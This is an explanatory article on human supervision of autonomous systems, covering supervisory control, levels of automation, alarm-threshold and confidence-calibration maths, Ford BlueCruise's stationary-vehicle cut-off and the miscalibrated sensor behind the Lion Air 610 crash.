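# Human supervision of autonomous systems: who calibrates, who monitors and who intervenes

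## What it means to supervise an autonomous system

People who supervise an autonomous system remain responsible for it without controlling its every action. They set it up, keep it accurate, watch it and step in when something goes wrong. *Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) defines autonomy as a machine's capacity to perform all or part of a task with little or no human intervention. This includes aircraft autopilots, missile batteries, driverless taxis and software agents, nearly all of which still depend on people in some way. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a working definition of oversight as a deliberate activity, in which an organisation assigns particular people to monitor a system and intervene when they see a risk. A passer-by who happens to free a stuck robot is therefore not supervising it, because no one assigned them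 to do so. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, trace the theory of supervisory control back to space flight. A signal between the ground and a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer the craft moment by moment. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed supervisory control, in which people set the goals and a computer on board handles the motion. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, applied the same division of labour to undersea vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms. Most of the vocabulary in use today comes from that period.

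### One robot, five arrangements

When scaffolding blocks a pavement, a delivery robot could squeeze through a narrow gap by the wall, drive off the kerb and along the edge of the road, or turn back and take a longer street. Who picks the route depends on how the company has arranged its supervision. A good way to tell the arrangements apart is to ask what happens if the human supervisor does nothing.

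Under continuous control, a person steers the robot with a joystick while watching its camera picture. If she lets go, the robot stops, provided the engineers built it that way. (A robot that held its last command would roll on into the scaffolding.)

The robot's software might instead plan the detour along the road and show it to a person, with a button to approve it. This is a human in the loop in the strict sense, meaning that the system waits for a person's approval before it acts. If nobody responds, the robot stays where it is. The parcel arrives late and pedestrians have to step around the robot, but it does not enter the road.

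With a human on the loop, the software picks the detour and sets off, and the robot keeps going unless the person watching presses "stop". The person has a veto, whereas the approval rule requires their consent. Even if the screen and the proposed route are the same, looking away for ten seconds only delays a parcel under the approval rule but lets a robot into traffic under the monitoring rule. Which default is safer depends on the system. Waiting is usually the less harmful mistake for a delivery robot, but a missile battery that waits for a distracted operator may let the incoming missile through.

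A person responsible for many robots cannot watch each of them, so a company may have the robots travel unwatched and send a question when their software finds no acceptable route, much as Waymo's driverless cars request remote assistance. This makes the person's silence harder to interpret. If a robot sends a question and nobody answers, it follows the fallback that engineers wrote, which may be to wait, retreat, or choose a route after a time limit. But if the software misclassifies wet concrete as firm pavement, the robot sends no question, and the person's silence reflects no judgement because she doesn't know about the problem.

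In the last arrangement, no person has a role during operation. The robot follows whatever route its software selects, and nobody can object. People decide before the trip which streets it may use, and someone has to fetch it afterward if it gets stuck.

One trip can involve several of these arrangements. The robot may travel unwatched for a kilometre, send a question about the scaffolding, and then switch to manual joystick control for the last two metres.

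### What a supervisor does

Sheridan's 1992 definition, quoted by Hawley and colleagues, describes supervisors as people "continually programming and receiving information from a computer" that is connected through sensors and mechanical parts to the process under control. His model has two computers. One takes the person's commands and offers advice, and the other runs the machine. For the robot, these would be the control-room software and the onboard software. The person ordinarily uses only the control-room software, and so learns about the street from what it displays.

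Sheridan gives the supervisor five roles. The supervisor *plans* by choosing what the robot should achieve and how, such as which districts to serve and whether a late parcel justifies using the road. She *teaches* by putting the plan into a form the computer can use, whether by entering a route, changing a setting or switching to another mode. While the robot travels, she *monitors* it, dividing her attention among the displays to check that all is well. She *intervenes* when it strays, by sending new instructions or taking direct control. And she *learns* from what happened, building a mental model, or working idea, of how the machine will behave in situations she has not yet met.

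The roles form three nested loops. In the innermost loop, monitoring leads to more monitoring, because an odd reading prompts a closer look. In the middle loop, intervention leads back to teaching, because a person who has stopped the robot must normally tell it what to do next. In the outermost loop, learning leads back to planning, as when a supervisor reroutes the service after a third blocked delivery on the same street. Hawley and colleagues base a training sequence on these loops. A person starts with monitoring and intervening, moves on to learning and teaching, and comes to planning last, with periods of real work in between.

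The list of five functions is a convenience, and Sheridan has varied it. His undated essay *Automation* names six, adding the diagnosis of problems between monitoring and intervention. The addition is useful because, from a control room, a robot stopped by scaffolding looks much like one stopped by mud on its lens, but a detour helps only the robot blocked by scaffolding.

Comparing the roles with the five arrangements also shows how much supervision remains when a company removes people from operation. Monitoring and intervening end, at least in real time, but somebody must still plan, teach and learn.

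### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 report also contained a ten-step scale that researchers have reprinted and reworded ever since. According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the two engineers wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The version below follows Sheridan's 1992 wording, as Hawley and colleagues adapt it. Only the first two columns are part of the scale, and the third follows from them.

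| Level | What the computer does | If the person stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person does everything | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | The computer waits |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
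| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The action has already happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The person may never hear of it |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines | The person may never hear of it |
| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | Silence makes no difference |

The step from level 5, where the computer needs the person's consent to act, to level 6, where the person can only veto the action, matters more than most of the other steps. Between levels 2 and 4, the computer only becomes more selective in its advice. From level 7 upwards, the computer acts first, and the levels differ in how much the person finds out afterwards.

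Cars have a separate scale, standard J3016 from the engineering standards body SAE International, which ranks driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 0 the driver does the driving, though the car may warn or brake in an emergency. A Level 1 feature controls either steering or speed. Level 2, partial driving automation, controls both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to act. At Level 3 the system does all the driving within its operating limits, meaning the roads, weather and speeds engineers designed it for. The person may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 system doesn't need that person within its limits, because it can bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, by itself. A Level 5 system would drive wherever a competent human could.

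The level numbers on the two scales do not correspond. At Level 5 on the 1978 scale, the computer waits for permission to act, while an SAE Level 5 car needs no driver anywhere. The question of what happens when the human is silent still applies to cars. If a Level 2 driver is silent, the system carries on, whether or not it is right. At Level 3, silence becomes a problem once the system has asked the driver to take over, and at Level 4 the vehicle must handle the situation without the driver.

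### What a single scale hides

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separated four functions that a machine can perform: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, and a single number for the system's overall level of automation would hide those differences.

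Two versions of the delivery robot might both be rated in the lower half of a ten-point scale, because a person decides in both, but they would fail in quite different ways. In the first, the sensors measure the gap beside the scaffolding, the software calculates whether the robot fits, a person chooses the route and the robot drives it. Automation is high in every function except decision. The person may choose badly from a good map, or make a sensible choice that fails because the map is wrong. In the second, a person looks at raw video, judges the gap by eye and chooses the route, and the robot does only the driving. Here the person may misread the video.

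A person who approves a route usually relies on information that the machine gathered and analysed, which limits how much protection her approval gives. If the map on her screen omits the kerb, she can approve the detour with full attention and still send the robot over the edge. A rating of "level 5" would describe the system correctly but would not show this weakness.

A single rating also doesn't show movement between levels. Sheridan distinguishes shared control, in which person and computer handle different parts of the task at the same time, from traded control, in which one hands the task to the other. Control is shared when a robot balances itself while a person steers, and traded when a robot drives alone until it reaches the scaffolding and then hands over to a person. The hard part of traded control is deciding when the exchange should happen, which a fixed level doesn't specify.

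The scale has no level that properly fits a system that asks for help. Level 8 is the closest in wording, but there the person queries the computer. A robot that acts alone all morning and then stops to ask a question is near the top of the scale for most of that time and near the bottom for a minute or two. The scale also doesn't account for the length of the veto window, so two seconds and two minutes both count as level 6.

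A higher level of automation does not mean a better machine. A coffee maker on a timer does its whole job without human input, yet it is a simple device. Critics have complained that the levels don't help designers decide which one to pick. *Modeling Human–System Interaction* answers that the original report was never meant to guide that choice, which seems a fair defence of the report but a poor one of people who have used the scale as a ranking. Parasuraman and colleagues did want to guide the choice. As Hawley and colleagues summarise the argument, designers should weigh the automation's reliability, the consequences of its failure, its effect on a person's workload and understanding of the situation, and the risk that people will trust it too much or lose their skills. They should sometimes keep a person active even where full automation would, in theory, perform better.

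### Why "in the loop" is ambiguous

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering. A person reads a machine's displays, decides what to do and moves the controls, then the machine responds and the displays change. Writers agree that a person with a joystick is part of this loop, but they disagree about what to call other arrangements.

Nahavandi describes a human-in-the-loop system as one that works for a time and then stops to wait for a command, and a human-on-the-loop system as one that can finish the task alone while someone able to interfere watches. Barshi (2024), who studies pilots and air traffic controllers at NASA, uses the terms differently in *In, On, and Out of the Loop*. He reserves "in the loop" for direct control, such as driving a manual car in stop-and-go traffic. A person who supervises automation is "on" the loop, and a person with no control, or no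 feedback, is "out" of it. In *Automation as alien*, Sheridan (2014) tells pilots and controllers that using automation often requires being "out of the loop", and advises them to know how to get back in and resume manual control. Barshi would therefore describe a pilot watching an autopilot as on the loop, while Sheridan might describe the same pilot as out of it. Many other texts use "human in the loop" for any human involvement.

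Part of the trouble is that the terms describe two separate things. Nahavandi uses them to classify a machine by what it waits for before acting, while Barshi uses them to describe what a person is doing at a given moment. In Barshi's sense, a person can be out of the loop even when the system's design puts them on it. He therefore places Tesla drivers who have fallen asleep at the wheel out of the loop, although partial driving automation requires them to watch the road.

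The Patriot air defence missile system has been described as both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop. Nahavandi classes it as in the loop because it selects a target by rules that people have set, then waits for an operator to confirm before firing. Hawley and colleagues report that in both Gulf wars Patriot engaged ballistic missiles in a fully automatic mode while operators monitored it, an arrangement Nahavandi calls on the loop. The two accounts are compatible if the label describes a mode rather than the whole system. In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the operator must approve an engagement before it happens, while in its automatic mode the operator can only veto it. SAE's levels also apply to the feature in use, so the same car can be at Level 2 on a motorway and at Level 0 in a car park.

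The strict sense, in which the system waits for approval, is the most useful of these because it at least specifies what happens when nobody responds. An unexplained promise to keep "a human in the loop" leaves that unclear.

### Engineers, technicians and operators

The person watching the delivery robot depends on decisions and work by people she may never meet, although the scales describe only one person and one computer. An engineer designed the robot, wrote its software and set its limits, including the narrowest gap it will attempt and how uncertain it must be before it sends a question. A technician installed and aligned its cameras, inspects and repairs it, and releases it for service. The operator works with the robot in service, and she is its supervisor when she monitors it or answers its requests.

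Their jobs depend on one another. Suppose the engineer has set the minimum gap at 70 centimetres, and a knock has left a camera slightly crooked, so that a 65-centimetre gap registers as 72. The robot doesn't send the supervisor a question, because its measurement is above the minimum. Her screen also shows 72, so the gap looks fine to her. She could intervene, but she would base that decision on the same wrong measurement.

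Gaube and colleagues draw a related distinction between three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight corrects or halts single outputs as they occur. Systemic oversight covers behaviour over many tasks and leads to recalibration, redesign or retraining. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. These kinds do not correspond exactly to the three occupations (a technician might contribute to any of them), and laws define roles of their own. The scheme is still useful because much intervention happens in a workshop or through a software update, days after the event that prompted it, rather than when someone presses a stop button.

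Calibration has two meanings in this work. Machine calibration is the adjustment of a sensor, a threshold or a confidence score so that its output matches reality. The technician does this when she straightens the camera until 65 centimetres registers as 65, and an engineer does it when he adjusts the robot's confidence score so that about nine in ten of the gaps it rates as 90 per cent likely to be passable really are. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on the system and how reliable it is in the situation at hand. A supervisor with well-calibrated trust might leave the robot alone on a dry afternoon and check every crossing in snow. Gaube and colleagues describe the same aim as appropriate reliance, which means intervening on the system's errors and leaving its sound outputs alone.

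Either kind of calibration can be good while the other is poor. A supervisor may trust a precisely calibrated robot in fog, where it has never been useful. An experienced supervisor may have noticed that a certain robot overestimates gaps and may allow for this, so her trust is fairly well calibrated even though the robot is inaccurate. If a technician then repairs the camera without telling anyone, the robot improves but her trust becomes miscalibrated, because she still corrects for the old error.

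"Responsible" is ambiguous too, with at least three senses. Suppose the robot with the crooked camera scrapes a pedestrian as it forces its way through the gap. The supervisor was responsible in the sense that watching the robot was her task. The crooked camera was responsible in the sense that it helped cause the injury, and so was whoever knocked it or passed it as fit for service. The company that runs the robots may be responsible in the sense of being liable, meaning the law makes it pay or otherwise answer for the harm. A person can have the task without causing anything, for example if a frozen video feed hides the accident from her, and an employer can be liable for something that none of its managers did or knew about.

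Sheridan's 2014 essay explains why the causes are often hard to untangle. When hardware fails, people can usually detect it and blame the automation, or its designer, installer or maintainer. More often, he writes, the cause is unclear. It may involve unusual weather or traffic, software whose designers had not foreseen quite this situation, or a slight misunderstanding by the people involved about what the automation knew or was doing. He recommends that developers adopt clear guidelines that allocate authority along with responsibility. This matters because an organisation can easily hand over one without the other. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight that gives people the responsibility for preventing harm but not the agency to prevent it. A supervisor who has ten seconds to veto a detour, but whose video arrives twelve seconds late, is in that position.

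## How engineers set operating limits and alarm thresholds

Engineers set a delivery robot's operating limits and alarm thresholds long before a supervisor starts watching it. These settings determine most of what she will be alerted to, and she has to notice everything else herself.

### From sensor reading to action

Suppose a car's radar returns an echo from 100 metres ahead, and its camera shows a dark patch between the lane lines. Software uses both to estimate the probability of a hazard in the road, say 3 per cent, and compares it with a threshold that an engineer chose. If the estimate is above the threshold, the car chimes or brakes. Otherwise nothing happens, and the driver never learns that the estimate was 3 per cent rather than zero.

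Operating limits apply earlier and don't depend on how the software rates any object. Ford's BlueCruise, a partial driving automation system, offers its hands-free mode only on certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, and only where it can detect lane markings on both sides. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes these limits in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). It counts the restriction to mapped highways as a strength because the software enforces it, rather than relying on drivers to obey. The hands-on mode, however, works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph, so the driver must judge whether the system can cope with a given road.

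### The threshold rule

A robot among pedestrians should sometimes stop even when a hazard is less likely than not, because stopping for a shadow wastes a few seconds, while failing to stop for a child may kill the child. Responding only when the probability of a hazard exceeds 50% would make the software right as often as possible, but it would treat the two mistakes as equally serious. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the standard way to weigh them, which is to choose the action with the lower expected loss.

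Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Responding is a mistake only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. Doing nothing is a mistake only if there is one, so its expected cost is p × C_miss. Responding is the cheaper choice when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_FA

and solving for p gives

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

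If a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1 per cent, so the robot should stop even for a shape that is 98 per cent likely to be a shadow. An engineer has to say how many needless stops she would accept to prevent one collision, but she doesn't have to put a price on a life, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms.

This short formula assumes that a correct response prevents all the harm. When emergency braking only makes a crash less severe, as is often the case, Elkan's full version subtracts the remaining harm from the harm a miss would cause. If braking would still leave half the harm, the threshold in the example doubles to about 2 per cent, because a less effective response needs stronger evidence.

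The costs also vary from case to case. In Elkan's example of a bank screening card payments, refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudster gains $20, approving a fraudulent payment loses the full amount, and approving an honest one earns 2 per cent of it. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the chance of fraud passes about 4 per cent, but a $100 payment only above about 15 per cent. Similarly, needless braking by a car is much more dangerous with a lorry close behind. A single fixed threshold is therefore a compromise between different cases.

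Different responses to the same evidence need different thresholds too. Suppose a needless chime does 1 unit of harm, needless emergency braking does 20 and a miss does 100. The rule gives a threshold of about 1 per cent for the chime and 17 per cent for the brakes. When the estimate falls between these thresholds, the car warns the driver and leaves the braking to her. The NTSB found this ordering in Ford's cars, where automatic emergency braking requires more certainty than the forward collision warning. The driver sees neither threshold, although together they determine which hazards she must respond to by braking herself.

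Some engineers fix the highest false-alarm rate they will tolerate, then set the threshold to catch as many hazards as possible within it, rather than weighing how bad each kind of mistake is. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) takes this approach with a warning system that uses sound to detect hidden road hazards. Because the software tests many short stretches of sound, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent came to 58 false alarms an hour in hazard-free driving. That figure is a rough extrapolation from about six alarms in six minutes of recordings. Even so, alarms per hour is a better unit to design with, because a driver can say whether she would put up with one a minute but can hardly judge a rate of 1 per cent.

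### Why most alarms are false

When hazards are rare, even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot meets a real hazard in 1 of every 1,000 situations, detects 99 per cent of the hazards, and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the harmless situations. In 100,000 situations there are 100 hazards, and the robot catches 99. It also raises 999 false alarms in the 99,900 harmless situations. The supervisor has to answer 1,098 alarms, of which about 9 per cent are real.

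If the robot caught all 100 hazards, the share of alarms that are real would rise only to 9.1 per cent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to about half, so engineers should focus mostly on how the robot responds to harmless situations.

People tend to misjudge how likely an alarm is to be correct. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a well-known example from breast-cancer screening, in which mammograms detect 80 per cent of cancers and correctly clear 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it. Asked for that figure, many people, including physicians, give the 80 per cent detection rate instead. A supervisor may make the same mistake if an engineer describes an alarm as "99 per cent accurate".

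Some workplaces have a far worse problem with false alarms than the robot's supervisor does. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) survey research on the alerts that warn security analysts of possible computer intrusions. They cite measurements from one site where about 1 alert in 10,000 related to a true attack. Overloaded analysts write rules that suppress whole classes of alert, or skim the queue by severity, and a skilled attacker can go unnoticed among the alerts they skip. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* reports estimates that 80 to 99 per cent of hospital alarms are false or clinically insignificant. Staff respond slowly to alarms, silence them or disable them.

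*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* traces the large number of false alarms to a "fail-safe" approach, in which engineers set thresholds very low to avoid missing critical events. The threshold rule seems to support this approach if the supervisor responds properly to every real alarm. If a miss costs 100 units and a false alarm costs 1, the 999 false alarms and one miss in the robot example cost 1,099 units, against 10,000 for having no alarm. But if the false alarms lead her to ignore one real alarm in five, about 20 hazards go unanswered, which costs more than all the false alarms together. An engineer who leaves this effect out of C_FA will set the threshold too low.

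It is unclear how much false alarms weaken people's responses to warnings. Song and Wolfe (2026), in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, note that false alarms have repeatedly made people less likely to respond (the "cry wolf" effect). In some driving simulators, though, warnings with a false-alarm rate above 20 per cent still shortened braking times compared with no warning. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of patient monitoring, found mainly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, positive effects in 14 and mixed effects in 4. An imperfect alarm can evidently be better than none, but engineers have to test it on the people who will respond to it, with alarms occurring as often as they will in service.

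Engineers must also choose how early to warn. Song and Wolfe showed dashcam clips to 46 young drivers and asked them which side of the road a hazard was on. When a tone sounded half a second before the hazard began, the drivers answered an average of 77 milliseconds after the hazard's onset, compared with 289 milliseconds when the tone and the hazard coincided. The early tone reduced accuracy by about 3 per cent compared with no tone. Every clip contained a hazard, so the experiment measured the benefit of early warning but not the effect of extra false alarms. To warn half a second earlier on a real road, an engineer must let the system respond to weaker evidence, which produces more false alarms.

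### Testing and correcting a model's confidence

The threshold rule works only if p is a genuine probability. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, an engineer can take the threshold straight from the cost ratio if the model is calibrated and the data are representative and plentiful. Calibration here refers to the model's confidence, so a model can be poorly calibrated even if technicians have aligned every sensor correctly.

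A neural network that classifies images produces raw scores, which a standard function converts into numbers that add up to one. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) warns that these numbers look like probabilities but may not match how often the network is right, and that networks tend to be overconfident.

Engineers test a model on labelled examples that they kept out of its training. They sort its predictions into bins by confidence, such as 80 to 90 per cent, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of predictions that were correct. A reliability diagram plots the share correct against the average confidence. The points for a perfectly calibrated model lie on the diagonal, while those for an overconfident model fall below it.

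Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |A_b − C_b|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, N is the total, A_b is the bin's accuracy and C_b its average confidence. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) calls ECE and the reliability diagram the standard diagnostics.

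A low average error can hide large errors in a small group of cases. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 99 per cent and an accuracy of 98 per cent, while the other 100 have an average confidence of 80 per cent and an accuracy of only 50 per cent. The ECE is only 3.9 percentage points, even though the model is badly overconfident in the 100 hard cases. Small errors also matter when the alarm threshold is low. If a model assigns a hazard probability of 0.5 per cent to cases where the true figure is 1.5 per cent, the error is one percentage point and hardly affects the ECE. With a threshold of 1 per cent, however, the software raises no alarm when it should. Engineers therefore need to check calibration close to the threshold as well as overall.

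The most widely used correction is temperature scaling. Engineers divide all the raw scores by a single number, the temperature T, before converting them into probabilities, and they choose the T that best fits a set of labelled examples. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. In a choice between "hazard" and "no hazard", a raw score of 4 corresponds to a probability of 98 per cent. With T = 2, the score becomes 2 and the probability falls to 88 per cent. Because every score is divided by the same number, the cases stay in the same order, and the model gets no better at telling hazards from non-hazards.

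Recent work has found calibration errors that a single temperature can't fix. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) shows that errors may be largest at particular levels of confidence, and proposes a temperature that varies with the level. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) considers tasks on which labellers disagree. If they split almost evenly on whether a patch of wet concrete is passable, a model that is 95 per cent confident either way is poorly calibrated, even if a slim majority agrees with it.

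### When conditions change

Engineers fit all these corrections to past examples, and the robot may later operate on streets that differ from those examples. The easiest difference to correct for is a change in how common hazards are. Suppose that half of the training examples contained a hazard, and that the model now reports a probability of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1. If only 1 in 1,000 cases in service contains a hazard, the odds shrink to 9 to 999, and the corrected probability is about 0.9 per cent, just below the 1 per cent threshold. Elkan proves the general formula for this correction, which holds only if hazards and harmless objects each look the same as before.

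The formula no longer applies when fog or a new camera changes how things look. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* cites earlier tests on image classifiers in which the usual corrections all became less effective on unfamiliar data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) reports what happened when temperatures fitted on one collection of chest X-rays were applied unchanged to another. The ECE did not consistently improve, and confidence in wrong answers rose in all four settings. A temperature below 1 pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1, which helps while the model is mostly right but also makes its mistakes look more certain. These results come from only four settings and may not apply to driving. Still, a supervisor who sees "97 per cent" beside a wrong reading has less reason to check it, so such a correction can leave her worse off than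 no correction.

*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* reports that its method stays reliable under severe shifts, provided the confidence values stay in roughly the same order. That condition may hold in light rain, but it seems less likely to hold if the software mistakes an overturned trailer for empty road, because some of its most confident answers are then also the most dangerous. Operating limits are partly a response to this problem. If engineers cannot vouch for a system's estimates in heavy snow, they can prevent it from running in those conditions.

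### Ford's 65 mph cut-off

Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in its 2022 Mustang Mach-E, the part of BlueCruise that controls speed, not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is travelling above 65 mph, even if the sensors have detected them. (The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, or NHTSA, puts the cut-off at 62 mph in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025).) Ford told the NTSB it was concerned about false alarms. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind.

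The base-rate problem partly supports Ford's reasoning. A highway has far more signs and bridges than stopped cars, so most stationary objects the radar detects are harmless. Needless braking becomes more dangerous as speed rises, but so does failing to brake for a stopped car. The NTSB cites a study that puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 per cent when the impact speed is 74 mph, and below 1 per cent at 39 mph. Even a very high confidence threshold would let the car slow when the evidence was strong enough, but Ford's cut-off prevents the cruise control from slowing for a stationary vehicle however certain the detection is.

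The car's automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The driver may then be the only protection left, as in two fatal crashes in early 2024 in which Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph.

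The owner's manual warned that adaptive cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system, but it did not specifically say that above 65 mph the car would not slow for stationary vehicles. Ford classes a vehicle as stationary only if the sensors have never registered it as moving, so the cruise control can slow for a car that stops in front of it and then ignore one that had stopped before it came into range. Drivers would have struggled to work out the limit from experience, because the two situations look much the same from the driver's seat.

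NHTSA reviewed 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents, covering several Ford models, and found a pattern of complaints that the cruise control had failed to respond to stopped or slow vehicles. Owners often described the lack of braking as unexpected and said they had needed to brake hard, or that the car's emergency system had activated. These complaints show that some drivers had to compensate for a limitation they didn't know about. They don't establish how common the problem is, since a driver who already knew about the limitation would have had little reason to report it.

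### When a known gap becomes the supervisor's to cover

An engineer who accepts a gap like this leaves someone else to cover it, and should at least tell that person specifically what the task is. Ford told drivers in its manual that they were responsible for watching the road at all times, which is true but too general to help them know what to watch for. It could have specified the speed, the missing response and the hazard by writing, "Above 65 mph, this car will not slow for a vehicle that was already stopped when the sensors found it." A dashboard message when the car passes 65 mph would be better still, because few people remember a manual when they need it.

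Disclosure might not have been enough, though, because the NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash. It also argued that expecting drivers to understand the sensors' limits while judging the risks of speeding is not an effective safety strategy. Ford let drivers switch off emergency braking while BlueCruise was running, and let them set its speed-limit-aware cruise control up to 20 mph above the posted limit. The NTSB recommended instead that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use and choose speed tolerances that reflect what the system can handle. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines tying a system's top speed to the capabilities of all its parts. Under such guidelines, engineers would have to justify letting a car steer itself at 75 mph if it could not reliably respond to a stopped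 vehicle at that speed.

A lower top speed also has drawbacks, since a car that holds to 60 mph on a 70 mph road may obstruct traffic, and its driver may be tempted to switch the system off. Better sensing would avoid that trade-off, and US regulators are pushing for it. From September 2029, a federal standard will require emergency braking in most new light vehicles to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, in darkness as well as daylight. Between 62 and about 90 mph, the standard requires the brakes to activate but sets no minimum reduction in speed. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 62 mph must start braking at least 146 feet away to stop in time. If the system in a car travelling at 74 mph started braking at the same distance, the car would still hit the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph unless the driver had braked sooner.

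## How technicians calibrate, test and release a system

Engineers set every threshold and operating limit on the assumption that the sensors are accurate. Technicians have to make them accurate, and a supervisor usually cannot check whether they succeeded. One of the best-documented failures involves a sensor that went from a repair bench in Florida to a Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia, where it set off a crash that killed 189 people. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), traces the sensor's history almost step by step.

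The sensor measured angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. A vane on the side of the aircraft's nose turns to line up with the airflow, and two resolvers inside the sensor each convert the vane's position into an electrical signal.

### From the repair bench to service

After repairing this kind of sensor, a technician takes a reference measurement by locking the vane at zero in a fixture and reading each resolver's output on a separate instrument. The output should be 45 degrees. If it isn't, the technician turns the resolver until the instrument shows 45. The next step is to swing the vane to its two end stops, about 100 degrees either way, and check the readings there. The instrument needs calibrating too, because all these readings depend on it. Xtra Aerospace, the Florida repair shop, required an outside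 laboratory to check its measuring instruments against national standards, normally once a year.

A sensor that is correct on the bench can still give wrong readings on the aircraft, perhaps because of rough handling in transit or a bad connection. The technician who installs it therefore tests it again by moving the vane to known positions and reading the values the aircraft's computer receives. The technician records the figures, and an authorized person signs the aircraft back into service.

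Parts wear and shift with use, so technicians may repeat the comparison at intervals to look for drift. The 737 MAX's angle-of-attack sensor instead had "on-condition" maintenance, meaning technicians checked it only after a fault message or an observed malfunction. This avoids a lot of needless work if sensors fail in ways the aircraft can detect, but a sensor that is steadily wrong may produce no fault message, leaving technicians with no reason to inspect it.

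### Why calibration errors are hard to see

The Lion Air aircraft had two faulty sensors, one after the other, on its left side. In the original sensor, the wiring of one resolver lost contact when it cooled. The aircraft's computers detected the invalid signal and replaced the airspeed and altitude on the captain's display with amber warning flags. Pilots reported the flags, and a technician eventually replaced the sensor. The replacement gave a continuous signal but read about 21 degrees too high, and its output was indistinguishable from that of a good sensor on an aircraft close to stalling.

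A supervisor may see the consequences of a calibration error without recognising the cause, because her display depends on the same faulty signal, as with the delivery robot's crooked camera. The 737's computers use angle of attack to calculate airspeed and altitude, so the Lion Air pilots saw a false stall warning and speeds and altitudes that differed between the two sides of the cockpit. These symptoms did not clearly point to the angle-of-attack vane, which someone had calibrated a year earlier on another continent.

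Spare sensors help only if the software compares their readings. The 737 MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose, with two resolvers in each, for a total of four measurements. But if a technician sets both resolvers in one sensor against the same wrong reference, their readings will match and both will be wrong. Comparing the left sensor with the right would expose the error, though it wouldn't show which sensor was wrong. With a third sensor, the software could identify the wrong one by majority, as long as the same mistake had not affected two of the three.

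### Lion Air 610

Xtra Aerospace repaired the replacement sensor in autumn 2017. Its technicians fitted a new vane, which leaves the resolvers free to rotate, so they had to recalibrate both resolvers. They used a different instrument from the one the sensor's manufacturer recommended. Their instrument had a switch for absolute (ABS) and relative (REL) readings. It showed the true angle in the absolute setting but subtracted a stored offset from every reading in the relative setting.

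Investigators later demonstrated the switch's effect by storing an offset of 25 degrees and calibrating a sensor in the relative setting. When the display read 45 degrees, the resolver was at 70. The end stops also appeared correct, because the instrument subtracted the same 25 degrees there. The sensor passed every test in the manual with both resolvers off by 25 degrees. The final bench test did not catch the calibration error because it used the same instrument with the switch in the same position.

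KNKT concluded that the shop had most likely miscalibrated the sensor in this way. This is an inference, because searchers found no piece of the sensor in the wreckage, but flight recorder data support it. The 21-degree difference between left and right appeared on the first take-off after installation. The shop had no written instruction giving the switch position, and one might have prevented the error. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had accepted the shop's instrument as equivalent to the recommended one after a comparison of specifications. That comparison would not have revealed the risk of such an error, which was about 700 times the instrument's specified accuracy of 0.03 degrees.

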